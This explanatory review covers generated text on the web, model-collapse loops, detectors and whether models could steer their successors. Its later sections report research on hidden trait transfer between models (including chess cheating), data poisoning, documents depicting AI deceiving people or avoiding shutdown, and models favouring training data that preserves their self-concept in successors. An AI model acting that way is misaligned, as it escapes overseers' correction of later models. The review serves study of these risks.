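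| Law | New English pages, April 2025 | 74% contain some generated text, 2.5% nothing else |
| Axios | New articles, from November 2024 | About half |

The results differ partly because the surveys count different things. A page that a person wrote and a chatbot polished is among the 74% in the Ahrefs count, but not among the 2.5%. Old pages, which no chatbot could have written, lower the shares for the web as a whole. Even the highest figures are below the 90% that a 2022 Europol report predicted for 2026, according to Axios.

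### What detector errors do to these numbers

Visokay and colleagues estimated false positives by running their detectors on pages from before 2022, almost none of which a language model could have written. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. They estimated how many generated pages it misses by testing it on texts of known origin, and it caught about 72.5% of the fully generated English ones.

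If 240 of 1,000 English pages are generated, the detector flags about 174 of them and 34 of the 760 human pages, or 20.8% of the total. The correction subtracts the false-positive rate (4.5%) from 20.8% and divides the result by the difference between the detection and false-positive rates (72.5% − 4.5%), which gives 24%, the actual share. Visokay and colleagues fit a more complex version that lets the error rates vary with the kind of page.

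The correction matters much more for pages without English. Open Pangram caught only 36.3% of the generated texts in the one non-English test collection, so the correction nearly triples the flagged share. A commercial version of the detector caught 70.8% of the same texts. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages that none of the test collections cover. If Open Pangram catches a larger share of generated texts on real pages than it did in the non-English test collection, the estimate of 17% for pages without English is too high.

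The main estimate also depends more on a single detector than the design suggests. The second detector, Binoculars, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. According to the fitted model, Binoculars flagged generated web pages barely more often than human ones.

Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for detector errors, but they compared detectors. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. It agreed with the commercial version on 96% of pages, according to Pew Research Center's methodology notes. Because most pages are human-written, however, the two would agree on about 90% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

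Correcting the 10% from Bestvater and colleagues with the English error rates above, but keeping their own 1% false-positive rate, still gives only about 13%, compared with 33% for English-only pages in the other survey. The remaining gap probably comes from differences in the score at which a page counts as generated, the exclusion of short pages and the weighting. The interval of 22.9% to 24.4% that Visokay and colleagues give for their overall figure covers only the uncertainty within their model, not the disagreement with other methods.

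### From web pages to the loop

For a loop that accumulates data, the share of generated text among new pages matters as well as its share of the whole web. In the bell-curve loop that Turgeman and Tirer analysed, later models improve at the normal rate as long as more than half of every new batch is real. The web meets that condition if 35% of new pages are generated, but Graphite's even split puts it exactly at the threshold. This comparison is rough because the web estimates count pages rather than tokens, edited pages are partly human, and the theory leaves out systematic bias.

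Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of all pages containing generated text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. At the recent pace, half of all crawlable pages would contain generated text by late 2029.

Generated text is also unevenly spread. In August 2026 it appeared on 29.5% of .com pages but on about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. The share was 11.6% among the few hundred most widely linked domains and 27.5% among the least linked. Sites in the two least-linked groups, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, accounted for 79% of the growth since the end of 2021. A developer can therefore avoid much generated text by favouring well-linked sites, but much rare human material appears on small and local sites.

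### Finding generated text in a corpus

A developer could also run a detector over the corpus and delete what it flags. In the example of 1,000 English pages, this would leave 792 pages, 66 of them generated. It would lower the generated share from 24% to about 8% but also delete 4.5% of the human-written pages. On pages without English, the detector misses most generated text, so the generated share would fall only from 17% to about 12%. Among pages that mix languages, filtering would delete more than a quarter of the human-written ones.

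Developers already use quality filters to remove junk from web text, but these filters can leave in fluent generated pages. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), Gemma 3 models trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens of filtered web text did better on eight tasks than models trained on a random selection.

Filtering does not remove all machine-generated nonsense from pretraining data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of meaningless text generated from word-sequence statistics, much as an n-gram model would. FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset built from Common Crawl, keeps about 3% of such pages. A search of two crawls with more than 443 million FineWeb documents found one, which the dataset's language filter had scored as English with a confidence of 0.985. The filtering is useful against obvious nonsense, but it relies on surface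 features of the text rather than its origin.

Developers may also loosen their filters as text runs short. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) trained models on scaled-down versions of Common Crawl and of its filtered subsets, using increasing amounts of computing power. He argues that hand-designed filters can lose their advantage when computing power is plentiful and data are scarce, because they discard data. The experiments concern quality filters in general, but looser filters would presumably also let in more generated text.

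*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole corpus instead of single pages, so that errors on individual documents average out. It compares the corpus with text from before generative models on three measures: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare word sequences thin out, and how much three small language models differ in how predictable they rate the text. Their ratings tend to differ more on human writing.

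In small tests, the method could tell generated documents from human ones fairly well, even when none of the scoring models came from the generator's family. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but each test had only 12 documents of each kind. On corpora mixed with repetitive hand-written templates, vocabulary alone tracked the synthetic share better than the combined score did. A simple alarm threshold meant to flag 5% of clean samples flagged 21% of the encyclopaedic, legal and clinical ones, and recalibrating it brought this down to about 4%. Most of these samples were written from templates.

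Computing time is another obstacle. On an ordinary processor, the full score took roughly 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens, which would mean more than 55 million hours for a corpus the size of Llama 3's. Graphics processors would cut this considerably, but Myakala and colleagues had none to test. They also didn't compare their score with existing detectors or test it on text that had passed through several generations. Their one attempt to show that removing contaminated text helps was inconclusive, because the contamination had done no harm. When they removed three quarters of the corpus, they began to delete the facts the model was supposed to learn.

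### Synthetic data that developers make on purpose

Developers also produce synthetic pretraining data themselves, in far larger proportions than the 1% that was harmful in some small experiments. In Nemotron-CC, a public dataset, 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens come from a model rephrasing web text, according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025).

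This practice differs from scraping the output of unknown models because the developer knows which items are synthetic and can change their share or weight, as the best-weighting calculations require. Each rephrased passage also starts from an existing document, which may be why rephrasing did no harm in the single-round pretraining runs described earlier. But that document may itself be generated, and if one model does all the rephrasing, its habits affect every passage in the same way.

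Developers judge synthetic training data largely by how well models trained on it score on standard tests, and those scores are unreliable if test questions have leaked into the data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) looked for generated documents that share a sequence of ten words with a test item. In the worst case, it found 5,991 among 10.5 million, or 0.057%. But this method can't detect rephrased text, which is why *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* did not use it to clean Nemotron-CC. The low figure therefore shows only that the rephrasing model rarely copied test questions word for word.

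### Evidence from deployed models

Models released since 2023 have generally become more capable even as the amount of generated text on the web has grown, so it is very unlikely that a catastrophic collapse has already happened. But this is weak evidence against milder harm, because developers increased computing power, data and filtering at the same time, and the resulting gains could easily hide a small loss.

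Schaeffer and colleagues point to studies showing that the output of current models lacks diversity, which they consider a more urgent problem than the popular version of collapse. But recursive training may not be the cause, because tuning a model to people's preferences narrows its output in a single round, even if its pretraining data are entirely human.

The style of the web is also changing in ways that could affect later models. Among dated pages published after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had about doubled in frequency since 2023, and that phrases like "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled. Visokay and colleagues expect that future models may write less like people and more like earlier models. Both teams measured web pages, but neither tested whether models trained on those pages had changed.

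A direct test would train two models with the same recipe and number of tokens, one on a crawl from before 2022 and one on a recent crawl. Comparing their test loss on human writing about older subjects, with rare subjects scored separately, would show whether the recent web is a worse source on those subjects. The test would be expensive at the scale of a frontier model, and a difference might still come from other changes in the web, such as sites that now block crawlers.

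## What the experiments do not show about steering

Comparing models trained on old and recent web crawls would not show whether a model's outputs could steer its successors. An effect on later models counts as steering only if the model produced its outputs because of that effect, whether or not it was aware of doing so.

### What steering would require

The idea combines three claims:

- Influence: some outputs change later models more than others do, or push them in a particular direction.
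- Choice: the model's outputs depend on that influence. If the same outputs had a different effect on later models, the model would produce different ones.
- Incentive: something rewards the model for its influence, so that training strengthens the dependence.

A model can influence its successor, choose to do so, or have an incentive to do so without the other two being true. A spelling mistake that one model makes often may spread to the next without the first model choosing to pass it on. A model might also favour outputs that it predicts will shape its successor and be wrong about their effect. A model with no incentive to steer its successor might still do so because a prompt asks it to, but there would be less reason to expect it.

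### What the replace and accumulate runs could detect

To test a model's influence on its successors, researchers would have to train successors on different selections of its output and compare them. The replace and accumulate experiments vary how much old data stays in the training set, but not which of a model's outputs go into it. Shumailov and colleagues used all the continuations that a model produced, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues and Kazdan and colleagues used random samples. In the curated loops, a person, a scoring model or a program selected the outputs, not the model that produced them.

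These experiments also rule out choice and incentive, because each model is trained before its successor. The successor's results are never used to update the earlier model's weights, so no training step could have made the earlier model's outputs depend on how they would affect the successor.

The measurements would probably have missed steering anyway. In their bell-curve runs, Kazdan and colleagues measured the squared distance between the fitted and true averages, and the total variance over all dimensions. Squaring removes the direction, so upward and downward drifts of the same size get the same score. Test loss would hardly register a change in a trait such as a model's favourite animal, which affects very little of the test text. A few experiments did track a specific trait, such as the gender gap in biographies, but none let a model choose what its successor learned.

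### Why trends in a loop settle nothing

Suppose a model recommends one brand of tea in 10% of its answers, and each generation trains on 1,000 answers from the last. Sampling drift alone typically moves that share by about 1 percentage point per generation and 3 points over ten generations, so a rise from 10% to 13% over that period would be unremarkable. If a researcher checked 20 such traits after the run, and the traits drifted independently, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one had moved by more than 6 points.

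In the loop with 10% real data, the real data caused the loop to return to its fixed point after a disturbance. In iterated learning, the prior that every learner shares has the same effect. Neither mechanism involves a model that takes its successors into account, so a return to a fixed point does not show that the models are steering toward a goal.

A steady change in one direction isn't evidence of steering either. A model that steered might produce such a trend, but so can low-temperature decoding alone, or users who prefer ginger cats. Distinguishing these causes would require a comparison that removes the decoding bias or the users' selection.

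These experiments are also not evidence against steering. The models had no alternatives to choose between, no information about what would happen to their outputs and no reward for affecting a successor, so the experiments did not test whether models would steer under those conditions. Even a trait that stayed constant across generations would not rule out steering, because a model might have steered by preventing the trait from drifting.

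### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments with other designs provide good evidence for influence. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data unrelated to it. In the basic version, a system prompt tells a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter keeps only correctly formatted numbers. Another copy of the original model, the student, then trains on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls much more often than before.

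Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on three small models. Each student trained on 10,000 lists, and a control student trained on lists from the same model without the special prompt. The largest effect they describe was in Qwen2.5-7B, where a student whose teacher was prompted to prefer Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. A statistical classifier trained to separate the lists of a panda-loving teacher from the control lists scored 0.53, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

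The effect was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral8B. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher preferred, for example when it preferred elephants, dogs or tigers. The teacher still influenced these students, but in a direction one would not predict from its prompt.

Cloud and colleagues also proved that one small training step towards a teacher's output can't move a student away from the teacher if both started with the same weights. If fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, the teacher's output for any input differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to the weights. A small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step and Δ is proportional to the squared length of JΔ, which is never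 negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it, even if the inputs are lists of numbers.

The argument depends on the models sharing their starting weights. That fits the finding that a preference for owls passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

More complicated traits can pass in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. Students trained on the answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 44.1% correct, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. When fine-tuning changed only the attention layers of both teacher and student, students reached 59.8%.

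In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on number lists, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. In a third test, students trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

The French and chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry much more information than the text. A model trained on scraped web pages gets only the text. In the hardest task, predicting the outputs of a small random network, the student learned part of the function from the probabilities and none of it from the text, although it did learn the answer format. The letter-counting students learned from text alone, so the probabilities aren't always necessary.

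LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt. A student trained on number lists from a wolf-loving teacher under Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Pretraining updates all the weights and uses text without a fixed prompt, so subliminal learning with number lists is weak evidence about web-scale loops. It is stronger evidence that data can change a model in ways that someone reading the data would not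 notice.

### Traits followed over several generations

Two teams combined seeded traits with chains of models. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and ran a chain of ten generations from each. Every student was a fresh copy of the original model and trained only on its predecessor's number lists. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Across the three chains, the share of answers that mentioned them fell like this:

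| Model | Answers that mention owls |
|---|---|
| Teachers, trained on text about owls | 100% |
| Generation 1, trained on number lists | 55.6% |
| Generation 10 | 21.1% |

Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but a measure based on their internal activations still showed a shift in the teachers' direction. When Vo and colleagues added the shift from one of these students to the original model's activations, the original model began to mention owls even without the prompt. A behavioural test can therefore miss a trait that a model still has.

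The decay rates describe only these three chains, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers for their high filter pass rates. Among eight teachers that differed only in random seed, the share of lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a trait grows when models repeatedly train on output that openly expresses it. They used seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and misanthropy. A judge model scored each trait from 1 to 100, and the team counted a chain as amplifying a trait if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points above the seeded model's. When the training data were freely written documents, amplification occurred in only 12 of 270 trials.

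Traits usually faded or held steady, and the rare increases depended on small details. One chain seeded with 24 examples amplified superstitious optimism, but with 26 examples the trait had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. Amplification generally came with less coherent text. In one chain, the model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

Traits were reliably amplified only under continual preference training, in which each model inherits its predecessor's weights and learns to prefer one set of answers to another. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly did not increase. The preferred answers always came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. The training rule therefore favoured whatever distinguished the latest model from the original, so this is another directed change that needs no steering.

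### Pretraining on text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested influence at a larger scale. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text minus documents that a blocklist flagged as being about AI. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. In these documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations took either the aligned action (the one their developers would want) or a misaligned one, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

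The models then answered questions about what an AI assistant would do, choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in one set of questions but not those in the other:

| Pretraining text | Misaligned answers, covered scenarios | Misaligned answers, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI documents removed | 31% | 22% |
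| With 1% text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With 1% text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The text about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios the text didn't cover and persisted after further training to make the models helpful and safe. After that training, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary web text gave misaligned answers 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with text about aligned AI. The model trained with text about misaligned AI also gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary model after the further training, so later training can reverse the direction of an effect.

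The error bars cover different wordings of the questions but not repeated training runs, so they don't show how much two models trained on the same mixture would differ. The synthetic documents were 1% of the pretraining data but roughly a tenth of the text on the subject, since the blocklist flagged about 9% of the data.

Other models, including GPT-5 Mini and Olmo 3, wrote the synthetic documents, so model output did change a later model in a particular direction, but the researchers chose that direction. Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training set, likewise shows that a small number of altered documents can teach a model a specific behaviour.

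### Whether models choose outputs for their effect

Influence is therefore well established, though uneven, but the evidence for choice is much thinner. The newest test is hypothetical. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open models on statements about what "I" refers to when a language model uses it. Each of the 25 resulting versions learned one answer: the model's weights, the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences. The statements contained no wishes or intentions.

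In one scenario, the model prepares training data for its successor. The data contain six equal groups of examples, each teaching a different answer to what "I" refers to. The model can keep the groups equal or enlarge one to half of the data, which makes the successor more likely to adopt that answer. The fine-tuned versions enlarged the group for their own answer in 67% to 88% of responses, depending on the answer. When they enlarged any group, they chose their own 74% to 99% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

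Fine-tuning may simply have made the models favour anything that resembled their training statements, rather than choose based on their influence over the successor. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the same question but remove the effect on the successor, for instance by stating that it won't train on these data. If the models still enlarged their own group, their choice would not depend on what happens to the successor.

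A second scenario comes closer to this test. The successor either kept or lost the thing the model identified with, such as its goal, and the model could decide whether to train the successor to identify with it too. In 59% to 83% of responses, the family, goal and preference versions chose a successor that kept it and added this training. In only 2% to 3% did they choose a successor that had lost it and train that successor to identify with the replacement. The unmodified models showed a similar pattern when asked about preferences. The models' stated choices therefore depended on what the successor would be.

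No actual successor model existed in these scenarios. The models picked from a list of options in a single reply, and Hao and Ho trained each version with only one random seed. The scenario about training data concerned the proportions of an existing dataset, whereas a model steering its successor through a training loop would do so through the text it writes.

### When influence pays

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the idea of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Their work bears on incentives, although it is not about generative models.

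Suppose a shop forecasts weekly sales of a product. A higher forecast leads the shop to display the product more, so average sales are 10 plus half the forecast. Sales also become steadier, with a variance of 30 minus the forecast. If the shop starts with a forecast of zero and keeps updating it to match the latest average, the next forecasts are 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20. At 20 the forecast is right on average, and the expected squared error equals the variance, which is 10. A forecast of 22 would be off by 1 on average, but the variance would be only 8, so the expected squared error would be 9.

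Perdomo and colleagues call a point like 20 stable because it is the best forecast for the data it produces. They call a point like 22 optimal because it gives the lowest error once the forecast's effect on the data is included. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions. Ordinary retraining isn't designed to find the optimal point, because each round treats the data as given. A loop that settled at the optimal point, when the stable point was elsewhere, would be better evidence for steering than a fixed point alone.

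In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when a learning system exploits its effect on its own future data. They distinguish an incentive that is present, where the behaviour would improve performance, from one that is revealed, where the training method would lead a capable enough learner to act on it.

In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best honest prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its randomness in the next round. If both numbers start with a variance of 1, honest prediction has an expected squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for one number lowers the error to about 1.25, because the wrong prediction adds 0.25 but removes the error of 1 on the other number.

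Ordinary training passed the test because each step reduces only the current error, which pulls the prediction back to zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. With this addition, training often failed the test. Learners that happened to predict more than 0.5 had easier data in later rounds, so the method copied them. Selection between learners rewarded this influence on later data, so no individual learner had to anticipate anything.

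As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier predictions. This worked in the simple tests but did poorly in a simulated news recommender.

The replace and accumulate loops resemble the ordinary training that passed, but they may still contain an incentive. In the biography chains, for example, the generated text became easier to predict, which made the next model's task easier, though no training step credited the earlier model for that. Testing on held-out real data also removes the benefit, because a model's output can't make real text easier to predict.

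Developers run something like the outer selection when they judge synthetic training data by how well models trained on it score on standard tests. If they use those scores to choose which model writes the data, they select that model for its influence on its successors. The selection favours high scores, but it might also favour other habits of the chosen model. By contrast, the users in the curated loops rewarded pictures for how they looked, regardless of how the pictures affected later models.

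### An experiment that would bear on the question

A direct test would follow one harmless trait, such as how often a model names owls as its favourite animal, through matched lineages that differ only in how their training data are selected. One generation would run like this:

1. The current model writes 40,000 outputs for a fixed set of neutral prompts, and a filter removes those that mention the trait.
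2. A selection method, which differs between arms, picks 10,000 of the remaining outputs.
3. A fresh copy of the original model trains on them.
4. The researchers measure the trait in this successor on held-out prompts, along with a decoy trait such as a preference for dolphins.

The comparisons between arms would separate the three claims:

| Arm | Compared with | A difference would be evidence of |
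|---|---|---|
| Researchers pick outputs that raised the trait in small test students | Random outputs | Influence |
| The model picks outputs after reading that they will train its successor | The model picks outputs after reading that they will be deleted | Choice |
| Models write the next data if their successors showed the trait most | Models write the next data if a random draw selects them | Incentive |

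In the test of choice, the selected outputs should train the successor in both arms, so that the arms differ only in the information the model has. The test should also run both with an instruction to spread the trait, to measure whether the model can steer, and without one, to measure whether it does so unprompted. For the incentive arm, researchers could also apply the remedy of Krueger and colleagues and randomly reassign successors before scoring the models. A model's score would then no longer depend on its own influence, and any advantage from steering should disappear.

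Random selection provides the baseline for drift, but measuring that drift requires more than one random lineage. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the number lists mattered much more than the seed used for training, so each lineage needs its own generated data. If the random lineages typically ended 3 points from their average, 20 lineages per arm would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 3 points between arms.

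The training set should stay the same size, because the filter removes very different amounts of data from different models and the amplification in Roe and colleagues' chains depended on small changes in the amount of data. The measurements should include prompts with and without the system prompt used in training, since the owl students showed their preference only when it was present.

The dose, meaning the share of selected outputs in each training set, should vary, with real data making up the rest. An idealised loop shows what to expect if the selected outputs have no special power. Suppose they express the trait 5 points more often than the current model does, real data express it at the original level, and each successor reproduces the average of its training set. If the dose is d, the trait settles 5d/(1 − d) points above its original level:

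| Selected outputs in the training set | Long-run rise in the trait |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 points |
| 10% | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 5 points |
| 90% | 45 points |

This calculation applies to outputs that express the trait openly, so testing it requires running the experiment without the filter. A rise much larger than calculated at a dose of 1% would mean that the selected outputs affect the model more than their share of the data predicts. With the filter in place, the selected outputs don't express the trait, so any consistent difference from the random lineages would point to hidden influence.

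With six arms, 20 lineages per arm and ten generations, each dose would take at least 1,200 training runs. That is practical for small models with LoRA, but subliminal learning disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, so researchers would have to repeat at least the main comparisons with full training before applying the results to pretraining.
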